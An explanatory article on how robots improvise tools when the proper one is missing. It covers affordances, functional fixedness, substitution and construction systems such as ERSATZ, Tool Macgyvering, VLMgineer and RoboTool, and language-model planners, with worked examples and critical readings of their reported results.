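# How robots improvise tools, reorder supplies and buy parts in unfamiliar situations

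## What does a robot have to work out when a tool is missing?

In robotics, tool improvisation means using whatever objects are at hand to finish a job when the proper tool is missing or broken. It is a problem for embodied agents, which are AI systems that sense and act through a real or simulated body. Robots on a production line seldom face it because engineers set out the right tool beforehand, but in homes, hospitals and workshops, tools break, supplies run out and parts wear down. In *What Stands-in for a Missing Tool?*, Thosar (2018) starts from the premise that a robot in a changing environment cannot assume the tool for its task will be there. Researchers call it tool substitution when the robot uses an available object in place of the missing tool, and tool construction when it makes a tool by joining objects or fabricating a new shape.

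Suppose a robot arm has to brush a dozen wooden blocks off a table into a bowl, which sits on a stool just below the table's edge, but the head of the brush has snapped off. Within reach are a hardback book, a sponge, a mug, a sheet of paper and a roll of tape.

### From the broken brush to the full bowl

The robot first has to detect the failure. A brush handle without its head still looks much like a brush, and an arm replaying a stored sweeping motion will pass the bare handle over the blocks and complete the motion as usual. The robot can detect the problem more reliably by checking whether the blocks moved.

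The robot then has to work out what the brush was for. Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025), in *Reasoning about Affordances*, describe this as breaking the usual tool down into properties and working out which ones the task needs. A saucepan can drive a nail because it is heavy, solid and flat, and the hammer's other features do not matter. For sweeping wooden blocks, the useful properties of a brush are a straight lower edge, enough width to gather several blocks at once and enough stiffness to push them. Bristles would matter for crumbs, so the right substitute for the broken brush depends on the job.

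Once the robot knows those properties, it can search the scene. Thosar considered it too time-consuming to be practical for a robot to pick up and try everything on the table, so it has to narrow the options before it moves its arm. Shape alone is a poor guide, because the sheet of paper has a fine straight edge but will buckle against the first block. *Tool Substitution with Shape and Material Reasoning Using Dual Neural Networks* (Shrivatsav, Nair and Chernova, 2019) describes a system that ranks candidates by shape and material together, and gives the example of a mug replacing a missing scoop. The book is the best candidate here in both shape and material, since the sponge is narrow and soft and the paper buckles.

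After choosing a book to replace the missing brush, the robot still has to work out how to hold and move it. In *Functional fixedness in tool use*, Munoz-Rubke, Olson and colleagues (2018) separate three kinds of knowledge in human tool use: what a tool is for, how it physically acts on other things, and how to grip and move it. They suggest that most people who were told the function of every instrument on a watchmaker's bench would still handle only some of them skilfully. The book has no handle, so the gripper has to close on the spine to keep the covers from falling open. The robot then has to lower the book until its edge touches the table and push slowly enough not to scatter the blocks. If it repeated the stored brush motion, the book would pass above the blocks because it is shorter than the brush. Text-only tests in *CreativityBench* (2026) suggest that choosing an object is easier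 than working out how to use it. Ten language models often selected a plausible object but failed to identify which part of it to use, or the physical mechanism that would solve the task.

After acting, the robot has to check the result. In *Tool Macgyvering* (2019), the robot physically tests its substitute and, if the test fails, tries the next candidate on a ranked list. This rule is sensible, but a good substitute can also fail because the robot grips it badly, so the robot may discard an object that it only needed to hold differently.

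Instead of substituting another tool, the robot could build one, for instance by taping the sponge to the brush handle. *Tool Macgyvering* (2020), a later paper under the same main title, combines substitution and construction in one system and adds strategies for deciding between them. The robot could also ask the person who wants the blocks moved, order a new brush and leave the blocks until it arrives, or stop.

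### Why the same book is not the same tool for every robot

Whether the book can serve as a brush depends partly on the book and partly on the arm. An action that an object makes possible for a particular agent is called an affordance. In his 1979 chapter *The Theory of Affordances*, the psychologist James J. Gibson explained that he had made up the noun from the verb "to afford", and that it refers to the environment and the animal together. His simplest example is the ground. A surface supports an animal if it is nearly horizontal, nearly flat, large enough and rigid enough, but how large and rigid it must be depends on the animal's size and weight. The surface of a pond, for example, supports a water bug but not a heavy land animal.

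Grasping works the same way. In Gibson's account, an object is graspable if it has opposite surfaces closer together than the span of the hand, so a person can grasp a five-inch cube but not a ten-inch one. For a robot, the span is how wide its gripper opens. A gripper that opens to eight centimetres can hold an ordinary hardback by the spine. A suction cup can lift the same book by its cover, but the book may slip sideways when it is pushed against the blocks, and a small arm may be too weak to lift it. A list of household objects and their uses, compiled from what people do with them, can therefore mislead a robot, because it will include uses that the robot's body rules out and omit some that a longer or stronger arm would allow.

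Gibson also held that people can perceive what an object affords without classifying it. Someone can use a stone as a missile, a paperweight, a hammer or a pendulum bob without deciding what to call it. Improvisation requires something close to this. Gibson's theory of perception is more contentious than his definition of an affordance. He thought that people ordinarily notice what an object affords and not its separate qualities, whereas the system that Shrivatsav and colleagues built infers a use from shape and material. The definition is useful to roboticists however perception works.

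### The software that does the work

Engineers can divide these steps among several kinds of software. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and produces text, but it doesn't move the robot. If someone gives it a photograph of the table and asks what could push the blocks, its output might be that the gripper should hold the book by the spine and push with it.

A robot can move by using a skill, a reusable behaviour such as grasping or pushing. Other software calls the skill with parameters that set the object, starting point, direction and force. A push skill written for boxes might work well with a book in the gripper if it gets the right values.

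The robot also has to check that its arm can physically do what the VLM proposes. It does this through task and motion planning, a joint search for a sequence of actions and feasible movements to carry them out. Suppose the book lies flat with its spine against a wall. "Pick up the book, then sweep" is a reasonable sequence, but the gripper cannot get around the spine. A planner that fixes the order of actions before checking the geometry will get stuck. A joint search can reject the sequence and find a longer one, in which the arm slides the book away from the wall, grasps it and then sweeps. The planner is still limited to the actions its designers defined, so if they allowed only brushes to sweep, it cannot find a plan that sweeps with the book.

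A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns images and instructions into robot movements without needing a written plan first. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers train these models on sequences of language, vision and robot actions. In other designs, a language model controls the robot by calling its functions as tools and reads the feedback after each call. The software in *Democratizing Robot-Use Agents* (2026) separates the robot tools from the model, so engineers can replace one without rebuilding the other.

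### When the ordinary use gets in the way

Familiarity with an object can make a new use for it harder to find. Psychologists call this functional fixedness. In the classic demonstration, published in 1945, Karl Duncker asked people to fix candles to a wall and light them, using materials that included tacks, matches and small boxes. The solution is to tack the boxes to the wall as candle holders. *Functional fixedness in chimpanzees* (Ebel, Völter and colleagues, 2024) recounts that fewer people solved the problem when the boxes were already in use as containers for the other materials than when those materials lay beside them. When Adamson repeated the experiment in 1952, people who received the tack box empty were twice as likely to find the solution.

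*Functional Fixedness in a Technologically Sparse Culture* reports the effect even among Shuar adolescents in Ecuadorian Amazonia, who have access to few specialised tools. The effect seems to require some learning about what things are for. In *Immunity to functional fixedness in young children* (2000), six- and seven-year-olds were slower to use a box as a support after seeing it used as a container, but five-year-olds were not.

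Ebel and colleagues found something similar in chimpanzees. Eight drank juice through a hose, while eight others only handled it. All sixteen then needed the hose to push a food pellet out of a tube. The drinkers took longer, and the same pattern appeared nine months later, although they had drunk through the hose only five times. They had noticed the hose, since they touched it as soon as the others did, but six of the eight sucked on it although it was dry, compared with one of the eight in the other group.

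Robots may well have a similar problem, because the text, pictures and demonstrations that developers train them on mostly show people sweeping with brushes and reading, carrying or shelving books. A VLM might never suggest sweeping with the book. A VLA told to do so might grasp the book and then shelve it, much as the chimpanzees sucked on the hose. The resemblance may be superficial, since the chimpanzees formed their habit after only five drinks, while a model's habits come from an enormous number of examples.

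Experiments on vision-language models (VLMs) offer indirect evidence that robots may be prone to fixedness. *Beyond Perception Errors* (Alam, 2026) tested 14 VLMs on pictures of finished games such as tic-tac-toe, asking who had won or lost. Accuracy averaged 67.1% under the usual rules and 52.5% on the same pictures when the rules were reversed, so that three in a row lost. When Alam replaced the words "winner" and "loser" with invented tags, accuracy under the reversed rules rose to 63.1%, which suggests that many of the errors came from the words' familiar meanings rather than from misreading the board. The experiments used board games and did not measure fixedness in robots, and stronger models have come out since.

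The results on choosing unusual tools are more encouraging. Gjerde and colleagues wrote 20 problems in which the usual tool is missing and four objects are available: two that people associate with the task but that don't work, one that is irrelevant, and one unlikely object that does work. GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024, chose correctly 85% of the time when the prompt told it to evaluate each object separately before deciding. This was within a percentage point of the score of the 100 people who took the same test. When the prompt asked only for the answer, the model scored 12 to 14 points below them. Fixedness in a model is therefore not inevitable, and changing the prompt can remove much of the deficit. But the test described the problems in words and gave the model a shortlist to choose from. Adding five more options made the test harder for both people and models,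 and a real kitchen contains many more objects than that.

Experiments with people also hint at what might help a robot. Munoz-Rubke and colleagues taught some of 153 students misleading functions for a set of tools, then gave them mechanical puzzles. The misleading knowledge caused people to get stuck on the simple puzzles but played no role in the harder ones. A good intuitive grasp of physics and fine motor skill both protected people against this, but creativity made no difference. If that carries over to machines, a robot with a good model of how a stiff edge pushes a block may have less need for creativity.

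### New object, new place, new use

When people say a robot can handle the unfamiliar, they may mean an object it has never met, a place it has never worked in, or a new use for an object it has handled many times. Sweeping with a book instead of a brush is a new use. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (2025) sorts changes to a task more finely, into visual, semantic and behavioural changes and combinations of these. A robot that copes with different lighting, which affects only what the camera sees, may well fail to sweep with a book, because that changes what its arm has to do.

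Much of the published evidence from physical robots concerns unfamiliar objects and places. *VLaRL* (2026) adds corrections learned in simulation to the output of a fixed VLA. On a real robot, these raised success at pushing star- and triangle-shaped blocks from 16 of 40 attempts to 23 of 40. Those shapes weren't used to train the corrections, but the task was still block pushing, and with so few attempts the improvement could be partly due to chance. *Qwen-VLA* (2026) describes instructing a two-armed robot to approach sunglasses, a plush doll and a toy duck, none of which had appeared in the model's pretraining. The paper presents this as a qualitative demonstration, and approaching an object doesn't show that a robot can use it as a tool. *Democratizing Robot-Use Agents* cites π0.5, a VLA that manipulates objects in environments it has not seen before, according to Physical Intelligence,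 the company that developed it.

These results don't show whether a robot would sweep with a book. They show that a robot can apply a known action to a strange block and find its way around a strange kitchen. A fair test of improvisation would keep the table and the book familiar and change only the book's job. Testers would also need to check the training data, because a robot that has already watched people push blocks with books is repeating a use rather than discovering it.

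## How can a robot find or build a substitute from the objects around it?

To replace its broken brush, the robot can compare the brush's recorded properties with those of the other objects on the table.

### Matching objects by their properties

Thosar built such a system and called it ERSATZ, the German word for a substitute. It uses 692 images of objects from 22 everyday categories. For each object, it records physical properties such as size, rigidity, weight and hollowness, and three functional properties: whether the object can contain, support or block something. Software extracted the shapes from the images, and a human expert estimated the rest, such as how heavy or rigid objects in each category tend to be.

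ERSATZ sorts the values of each property into four grades. A grade counts as typical of a category if at least 35% of the objects in that category have it. To replace a tray, the system separates the properties that matter for carrying things from those that don't, such as colour, by comparing the typical tray with the typical object that supports things. If the two are similar enough, it treats support as part of a tray's function, and the properties they share become the requirements for a substitute.

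The system compares these requirements with each candidate using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of properties two lists share by the number of distinct properties across both. Thosar gives the example of choosing between a plate and a mouse pad. Suppose the substitute has to be rigid and flat. A plate that is rigid, flat, round and white shares two of four properties, for a score of 0.5. A mouse pad that is soft, flat, rectangular and leather shares one of five, for a score of 0.2. ERSATZ accepts scores above 0.35, so it would take the plate and reject the mouse pad. The plate meets both requirements but scores only 0.5 because being round and white adds two properties to the combined list. The index can therefore favour an object with fewer listed properties over a better substitute with more.

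To test the system, Thosar wrote 22 scenarios, each with a missing tool and five random objects, and asked 14 experts to choose a substitute. ERSATZ agreed with the experts in 20 of the 22. If each scenario had a single preferred answer, random picks would have matched it about four times. The test was not fully independent, however, because the system also relied on human judgment. An expert had supplied many of the object properties it used, such as whether an object is rigid or supportive. No robot used a plate to carry drinks, because Thosar left gripping and moving the substitute for later work.

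ERSATZ gives every requirement the same weight. In many jobs some properties matter more than others, and the weights can determine which object scores highest. Suppose the robot compares the hardback book, the bare brush handle and the sheet of paper, and rates each from 0 to 1 for length, stiffness and edge width. Each object's score is the weighted average of its three ratings.

| Object | Length | Stiffness | Edge width | Score with equal weights | Score with length at 60%, the others at 20% | Score with edge width at 80%, the others at 10% |
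|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardback book | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | **0.73** | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Brush handle | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.70 | **0.82** | 0.28 |
| Sheet of paper | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.57 | 0.58 | **0.87** |

With equal weights, the book scores slightly higher than the handle. If length gets most of the weight, the handle scores highest, which would make sense if the blocks lay at the far end of the table, out of the book's reach. If edge width gets most of the weight, the flimsy paper scores highest.

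The paper scores highest because adding the ratings lets a wide edge make up for a lack of stiffness. Multiplying them would put the book first at 0.36, followed by the handle at 0.10 and the paper at 0.06. Setting a minimum stiffness would also rule out the paper. With either method, someone still has to decide that sweeping blocks requires stiffness.

### Joining two objects

If no single object can replace a missing tool, a robot might be able to combine two. The 2020 *Tool Macgyvering* system considers both options. A person names an action (hitting, scooping, flipping, screwing, raking or squeegeeing) and places a set of objects in front of the robot. A depth camera above the table records the objects' shapes, and a handheld spectrometer helps identify their materials by measuring how strongly their surfaces reflect different wavelengths of light.

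The system considers every pair of objects, with one as the working end and the other as the handle. For a hammer, one neural network estimates from the first object's shape how well it would work as a head, and another does the same for the second object as a handle. The system multiplies the two estimates, so a pair with a useless handle scores low even if the head is good. To judge the material, another network compares the spectrometer reading with readings from materials that suit the action. The researchers chose these materials by hand, such as metal or wood for hitting and foam for a squeegee.

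The system also has to judge whether the two objects will hold together. The robot can join them by piercing one with the other, gripping one with pliers or tongs, or using magnets. The system lines the objects up like the parts of an ordinary tool, finds where they should meet, and measures how far that point is from the nearest place where they can join. The score gets worse as the distance grows. Piercing carries an extra penalty because it can damage an object. The system rules out any pair that can't be joined.

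It then adds the scores for shape, material and attachment with equal weights and ranks the pairs. A robot arm builds and tests the pairs in that order until one works. It built one screwdriver from a coin gripped in pliers. The system could not tape the sponge to the broken brush's handle because it cannot join things with tape. But if the handle had a sharp point where it snapped, the robot might push it into the sponge.

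The researchers tested construction on 60 sets of ten objects, each with one pair that people had judged to be correct. The system eventually found 58 of the 60 pairs. On average, the correct pair ranked about sixth out of around 100, and in 67% of cases it was in the top five. A robot working down the list would build and discard about five bad tools before it reached a good one. That may be acceptable with pliers and coins, but piercing a piece of foam five times may damage it too much to use.

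Much of the improvement over earlier systems came from considering the material. The 2019 *Tool Macgyvering* system, described in its paper as the first to construct tools on a physical robot, relied on geometry and found only 27% of the same 60 pairs. A later version found 60%. Choosing the wrong material, such as foam for a hammer, accounted for 91% of these two systems' failures.

The test conditions were favourable. The researchers spaced the objects apart and turned them so that the robot could grasp them easily. They also specified the motion for each action beforehand and assumed that the robot could see whether its tool had worked.

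The system also had difficulty choosing a single object. In 36 sets of ten objects, the part of the system that handles substitution put the right object first 53% of the time and in the top five 86% of the time. It put the right object first in 28% of sets when it used only shape and in 22% when it used only material. Some mistakes came from the sensors. For example, a closed metal can ranked second for scooping because its reflective surface made it look like a bowl in the depth image.

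When a set contains both a usable object and a usable pair, the robot has to decide between substitution and construction. The researchers compared three rules on 30 such sets, after asking three people which option was better in each:

- A rule that preferred any substitute above a fixed score, and otherwise built something, agreed with the people in 20% of cases.
- A rule that judged a constructed tool by its overall shape, as if it were a single object, agreed in 60%.
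- A rule that compared the total scores directly, with the difficulty of attachment counting against construction, agreed in 83.33%, or 25 of the 30.

Random choice between the two options agreed 36.67% of the time. The expected rate is about half, so the gap shows how small the test was.

The 20% result also makes the 83.33% less impressive. The rule that preferred substitutes almost always chose one and was usually wrong, so the people must have preferred the constructed tool in most of the 30 sets. A rule that always built something might have scored close to 80%. The test therefore gives little evidence that the best rule can recognise when a simple substitute is good enough. The best rule also considers only physical fit, so the robot could join two objects even when a book within reach would do. The researchers acknowledge that effort, risk and the limits of the task should count too.

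### Finding out which properties matter

In both of these systems, people supplied much of the knowledge about what makes a tool suitable. *Creative Robot Tool Use by Counterfactual Reasoning* (Akbulut, Satheesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that works this out by experiment. Its counterfactual experiments test whether the old tool would still have worked if it had been shorter, heavier or straighter.

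The robot must already know how to do the task with one tool. In one of the three tasks, it can pull a puck towards itself with a toy hockey stick and must then do so without the stick. Software first builds 3D models of the stick and the puck from images and puts them in a physics simulator. A VLM receives a picture of the stick and a description of the task, and proposes properties that might matter, such as the length of the shaft or its angle to the blade. The researchers ran the VLM ten times and kept the six properties it proposed most often.

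Editing software then changes one property at a time, and the simulated robot tries to pull the puck with each altered stick. A property counts as causal if changing it affects how often the robot succeeds. Shaft length, shaft diameter, blade length, angle and mass all had strong effects on pulling, while the blade's thickness and width had almost none. The robot next tries combinations of the causal properties to find which values work. Dropping the irrelevant properties first helps because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of properties. With five settings for each property, going from six properties to four cuts the combinations from 15,625 to 625.

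The robot then assesses the real objects. To assess a selfie stick, it takes a single view from its depth camera and adjusts the model of the hockey stick, changing the length, then the angle and so on, until the model matches the selfie stick as closely as possible. The robot considers the selfie stick suitable if the adjusted model has values that worked in simulation. It also uses the adjusted model to determine where to hold the selfie stick and which part should touch the puck. The camera cannot measure mass, so the robot lifts the selfie stick, estimates its mass from the forces on the robot's joints, and stops if it is too heavy.

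In the second task, a robot arm that could already scoop small candies from a bowl with a wooden spoon had to choose a substitute from objects that included a plastic cup, a cardboard bowl, a spatula and a toy shoe. In the third, Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot fitted with an arm, had to step onto something, such as a milk crate or an aerobic step, to reach an object on a high shelf. The platform also had to fit between two obstacles.

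The researchers tested the objects on the real robots to find out which were suitable. They then ran their method ten times on each task and counted how many of the suitable objects it put at the top of its list. If two objects were suitable, for example, only its top two choices counted. The table gives the average share of suitable objects it found, alongside the results of other methods.

| Task | Candidates | Akbulut and colleagues | GPT-5.2, from a photograph | Best result among the vision-based methods | With full 3D models of the candidates |
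|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulling a puck | 7 | 90% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
| Scooping candies | 9 | 40% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Reaching a shelf | 8 | 66.7% | 0% | 66.7% | 100% |

These scores measure how well each method chose tools, not how often the robot finished the job. They are also coarse. The averages and spread in pulling and scooping are what one would expect if each task had only two suitable candidates, in which case one wrong choice would halve that run's score. In reaching, the method only tied with CoTDet, a vision model that predicts which objects suit a task. Reaching involves stepping onto a platform, which is a familiar use for several of the candidates, so a model that has learned ordinary uses is at less of a disadvantage.

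Methods that relied on appearance often ranked the crowbars highly for pulling because their shape looked suitable, although they were too heavy for the arm. Giving GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, the objects' 3D geometry as well as a photograph did not help. It scored 15% in pulling and zero in the other two tasks. A newer model would still have to guess the objects' weight, though it might guess better.

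The method had weaknesses at almost every stage. The VLM missed about 4% of the causal properties, at first including the tool's mass, and later stages cannot recover a missed property. The editing software could not make about 14% of the proposed changes, and the software that divides an object into parts succeeded only about 66% of the time. When the robot tried to match a solid box to a table, the empty space under the table prevented it from recovering the table's height, so the researchers used a VLM as a second check on hollow objects.

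Twenty-two people also picked the relevant properties from a list that the VLM had generated. The majority's choices overlapped with the method's by 83% in pulling, 86% in scooping and 66% in reaching. The method's advantage over asking people or a VLM is that it also finds the working range of each property, which the robot needs to judge, for example, whether a particular stick is long enough.

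### Designing a tool from scratch

All this helps only if something suitable is within reach. In *VLMgineer*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) instead had a VLM design a new tool and the motion for using it. Their system, developed at the University of Pennsylvania, combines the VLM with evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies the best designs so far and keeps the improvements.

The VLM receives the code for a simulated scene, a picture of the scene and a description of the task. It designs each tool by writing code that specifies the sizes of rectangular blocks and how they connect. Some tools replace the gripper at the end of the robot arm, and others attach to its fingers. For each tool, the VLM also writes several lists of positions for the arm to move through. The simulator runs every combination of tool and motion and scores it from 0 to 1, for example by how close a cube gets to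 its target.

The system gives up to five of the best combinations back to the VLM and tells it to either change one thing about a tool or combine parts of two tools. In most tasks, 20 copies of the VLM each proposed ten tools with ten motions for each tool, or 2,000 tool-and-motion combinations per round. After three rounds, or about 30 minutes, the system returned the best combination. In a task that involved scooping up small spheres, an early scoop let them bounce out of the top, and later designs had guard rails. The full search scored higher than a version that stopped after the first proposals.

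Gao and colleagues tested the system on 12 simulated tasks, which included dragging a cube from beyond the robot's reach, taking a cookie from a jar, and pulling one book from a row without moving the others. The ordinary gripper failed at most of them, as the researchers had intended. On average, the system showed a 64.7% normalised improvement over tools that a VLM made from people's descriptions. On four tasks with existing tools from RLBench, a collection of simulated robot tasks, the improvement was 24.3%.

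The comparison between the VLM and human designers was uneven. The human designs came from three students: one who studied robot learning, one who studied language models, and one with no relevant research experience. Each had five minutes per task to describe a tool and a motion in words. The VLM turned each description into five tools with ten motions each, so the simulator tried 50 versions of a student's idea, compared with 6,000 combinations in most runs of the full system. The students could not revise a design after seeing it fail. The result shows that a long automated search beats one quick description. An engineer with the same simulator and an afternoon to use it might do much better.

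Gao and colleagues point out a similar limitation in the RLBench comparison. The RLBench tools resemble common sticks and spatulas and were not optimised for these tasks. For example, spheres could roll off the sides of the spatula, whereas the new scoop had edges to hold them in.

The 2025 paper describes only simulations. The team later extended the work to a physical robot, and according to the abstract of the *VLMgineer* paper for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, the tools and motions transferred "seamlessly". The *VLMgineer* project page shows three of the tasks on a real arm: gathering spheres, lifting a plate and moving a ball. Both are the team's own accounts rather than independent tests, and none of the three tasks involves a soft object. 3D printing can turn some of the designs into real tools, according to *Helping robotic arms solve problems using tools* (2026), a university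 news article in Penn Today. To replace its brush this way, a robot would need access to a printer and time to wait for the print.

### What the robot needs before it starts

All of these systems would need more information than a broken brush and a table of objects could provide. ERSATZ, for example, would need to know each object's category and have an expert's estimates for that category. If nobody had described hardback books, it could not compare one with the brush.

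The 2020 *Tool Macgyvering* system can handle unfamiliar objects, and all 58 objects in its construction tests were new to it. But it can only look for tools for six actions, which don't include sweeping. Raking is similar and might work for wooden blocks. To add sweeping, its designers would have to collect examples of sweeping tools, list suitable materials and program the motion.

Akbulut and colleagues' method needs neither a list of suitable materials nor models of the candidate objects. In that respect, it needs less information than RoboTool, a language-model planner that receives the objects' positions and properties in advance. But the robot must already be able to sweep with the brush and have a 3D model of the brush from before it broke. The researchers suggest that a downloaded model of a similar object, scaled to the right size, could replace a reconstruction.

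Somebody has to give Gao and colleagues' system a simulation of the table and the blocks, and a rule for scoring the result, but the system doesn't need an old tool or a known skill. The researchers wrote a separate scoring rule for each of their 12 tasks. For the blocks, the rule might count how many end up in the bowl, but it would also have to penalise knocking the mug off the table if the robot's owner cares about the mug.

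So the two newer methods need less prior knowledge about tools, but they depend much more on the simulator, and the accuracy of its physics limits how good their choices can be.

### Soft, worn and fragile objects

The simulated physics seems fairly trustworthy for rigid objects. Akbulut and colleagues tested 24 candidates across three tasks and attributed two wrong classifications mainly to physical properties that the simulation left out. These involved two of the nine objects in the scooping task: the toy shoe, which is soft, and the metal spoon, whose mass is unevenly distributed.

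More detailed shapes would not have solved the problem, because even a perfect model of a shoe's surface does not show how far the shoe will bend. When the researchers supplied full 3D models of the candidates and tried each in the simulator, the scores for pulling and reaching rose to 100%, but the score for scooping rose only to 50%.

Simulators can represent soft objects. *RobotSmith* (2025), another system that uses VLMs to design tools, includes tasks with deformable objects and fluids. But it is difficult to find the right values for a particular object's properties, such as stiffness. A sponge that can push a block when dry may fold when wet. Friction is also difficult to determine. Some people in Akbulut and colleagues' survey thought it mattered, but the method cannot account for it because the robot would have to interact with each object to measure it.

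Wear is harder to detect. A walking cane with a cracked shaft has the same length, diameter and angle as a sound one, and almost the same mass, so it would pass a check of every property that matters for pulling but might snap in use. The spectrometer in the *Tool Macgyvering* system might not help, because the software learned to distinguish wood from foam, not sound wood from rotten wood. Even recognising the material is unreliable with new objects. In earlier research that *Tool Macgyvering* cites, accuracy fell from 94.6% in validation to 79% on objects new to the software.

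In the scooping task, the robot succeeds if it lifts any candy at all, so it could chip a drinking glass against the bowl and still succeed unless the simulation included breakage and the score penalised it. VLMgineer's simulation is even further from real materials. Gao and colleagues told the VLM to make each part weigh no more than a few grams, whatever its size, to make the arm's movements easier to calculate. A long, thin hook made of rigid blocks can lift a box in such a simulation, but a printed copy might bend or break.

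Sometimes the simulation leaves out the riskiest part of the job. Akbulut and colleagues had no simulated version of Spot's walking controller, so they placed the simulated robot on top of each platform. This tested whether a platform was high enough for Spot to reach the shelf, but not whether it would slide or tip as the robot climbed on.

The robot can fill some of these gaps by handling the object, as when it lifts a stick to find out how heavy it is. Before sweeping with the sponge, the robot could press it lightly against the table and measure how much it gives. The same test might crack a wine glass, so the robot would need to know the glass was fragile before touching it.

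## How do language models turn an unusual object into a plan?

Once a robot has found a promising object, it still has to work out the steps for using it. Akbulut and colleagues' robot started from a task it could already do, and Gao and colleagues tried thousands of motions in a simulator. A language model can instead write the plan from a description of the scene. *Creative Robot Tool Use with Large Language Models* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example, RoboTool, in which OpenAI's GPT-4 chooses the object and writes the code that moves the robot.

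### Pulling in a milk carton with a hammer

In one of RoboTool's tasks, a robot arm has to get a milk carton that is out of reach, and a hammer is among the objects nearby. GPT-4 receives a text description of the task, the position, size and physical properties of each object, and the robot's limits, including how far the arm can reach. Four modules then run in turn, each with its own prompt for GPT-4.

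The Analyzer looks for anything that could make the task impossible, without being given a list of things to check. Here it compares the carton's position with the arm's range and finds that the carton is too far away. In another task, a four-legged robot has to cross from one sofa to another, and the text gives the sofas' positions and sizes without mentioning a gap. The Analyzer determines that the gap is 40 centimetres and that the robot can walk across only 10.

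The Planner receives the original text and the Analyzer's finding. It describes what each object could contribute, then writes a list of steps using the robot's skills. For the carton, the plan is to use the hammer as an L-shaped hook. The robot grips the handle, puts the head behind the carton, drags the carton closer, then lets go of the hammer and grasps the carton.

The Calculator computes the positions and distances. Suppose the arm can reach 60 centimetres and the centre of the carton is 75 centimetres away. The carton is 8 centimetres deep, so its far side is at 79. If the hammer's head is 30 centimetres from the gripper and the robot lowers it at 82, just behind the carton, the gripper is at 52, which is within reach. The robot then pulls back 3 centimetres to close the gap and another 25 to bring the centre of the carton to 50, where the gripper can reach it. If the Calculator ignored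 the carton's depth and put the head at 78, the hammer would come down on top of the carton.

Finally, the Coder turns the steps and numbers into a Python program. The program can look up where an object is while it runs, but GPT-4 writes it only once, before the robot moves.

### Six tasks on two robots

Xu and colleagues tested RoboTool on six tasks, three with a Kinova arm and three with a Unitree Go1 quadruped. The table shows how many of ten attempts at each task succeeded. The two middle columns of results are for versions with one module removed, which the researchers tested only in simulation.

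| Task | Simulation | Without the Analyzer | Without the Calculator | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm: pull a milk carton into reach with a hammer | 9 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Arm: push a can onto a strip of paper with a stick, then pull the paper closer | 7 | 4 | 1 | 7 |
| Arm: join magnetic blocks into a stick and press a distant button | 8 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Quadruped: bridge the gap between two sofas with a surfboard | 10 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
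| Quadruped: push a small box against a large one and climb both to reach a sofa | 10 | 7 | 0 | 8 |
| Quadruped: turn a surfboard and a yoga roller into a lever and lift a heavy cube | 8 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| **Total out of 60** | **52** | **25** | **15** | **46** |

Xu and colleagues attribute the drop from 52 to 46 mainly to perception errors and failures in executing skills, such as when the quadruped fell on the soft sofa. The quadruped accounted for four of the six lost successes. Its simulated score was generous because people judged those runs from the generated code, which can look correct even if the robot would fall off the sofa. With ten attempts per task, some of the difference may also be chance. The lever task went slightly better on the real robot than in simulation.

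Removing either the Analyzer or the Calculator ruined the carton task. Without the Calculator, the positions were wrong. The Analyzer mattered because it made the problem explicit. A version that lacked both modules mostly failed to identify the hammer as a tool for this task. In the lever task, most of its plans set up the lever, but they tended to ignore the cube's weight and assume that the surfboard would lift the cube by dropping. When GPT-4 wrote code directly from the description, with no other modules, it succeeded in only 4 of 60 attempts.

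The Analyzer also kept the robot from using tools it didn't need. When the researchers narrowed the gap between the sofas or lowered the sofa, the full system tended to walk or climb without a tool, while the version without an Analyzer tended to use one anyway. Avoiding unnecessary tools may be as useful as being able to come up with a use for the surfboard, because using a tool when none is needed wastes time and adds risk.

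### What RoboTool received in advance

The researchers had solved much of the problem of finding and handling objects before GPT-4 began to plan. In the arm's simulated tasks, the system had the exact position and size of every object. In the room where the real quadruped was tested, two fixed cameras located each object by its printed marker, and a database held its measurements. The real arm located objects itself, using an image-recognition model and depth measurements, but the researchers told it where to grasp each one.

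The researchers also adjusted the arm's movements to particular tasks. A hammer's centre is a poor place to hold it, so they manually added a correction for it. For the can, they scripted a path that avoided collisions. The magnetic blocks stick firmly only on their flat faces, so they set a fixed order in which the arm moved up, across and forward.

To sweep blocks with a book, RoboTool would need someone to tell it that the book is stiff, how long it is and where to grip it. GPT-4 would then have to work out a plan from that description, much like solving a hard word problem. The results show that a language model could often do this in 2023, but the robot had not discovered for itself that the book was stiff or that the carton was out of reach.

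### Planners that watch the robot work

Newer systems give the planner a camera view so that it can respond to what happens. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), by Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team, describes a VLM, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, that does the planning and a VLA, Gemini Robotics 1.5, that produces the movements. The planner sends the VLA short instructions in ordinary language and uses the camera images to check that each step is finished before sending the next. It can also call other software, such as a web search. If asked to pack a suitcase for London, it could, with permission, look up the traveller's itinerary and the weather forecast, then tell the VLA to put the rain jacket in the luggage.

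The team tested the pair on eight long tasks with two kinds of two-armed robot. Three tasks required a web search, including sorting rubbish and packing the ingredients for a mushroom risotto. Scoring included partial credit, so a robot that only packed two of the three risotto ingredients would get 75%. The VLA scored at most 44% on its own and often near 80% with the planner.

The same VLA did much worse with a general-purpose model as its planner. When Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the instructions, 44.5% of the subtasks failed, more than half of them because of bad plans or instructions. With the specialised planner, 22% failed: 9% because of planning, 9% because of the VLA's movements and 4% because a step ended too early or too late. Movement failures had been 13% with Gemini, and clearer instructions from the specialised planner may have made the VLA's job easier.

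The company reported these results itself, and none of the eight tasks required an improvised tool. Still, the results show how much a long plan depends on recovering from failed steps. A robot that failed each step 22% of the time and could not retry would finish a four-step job only about 37% of the time.

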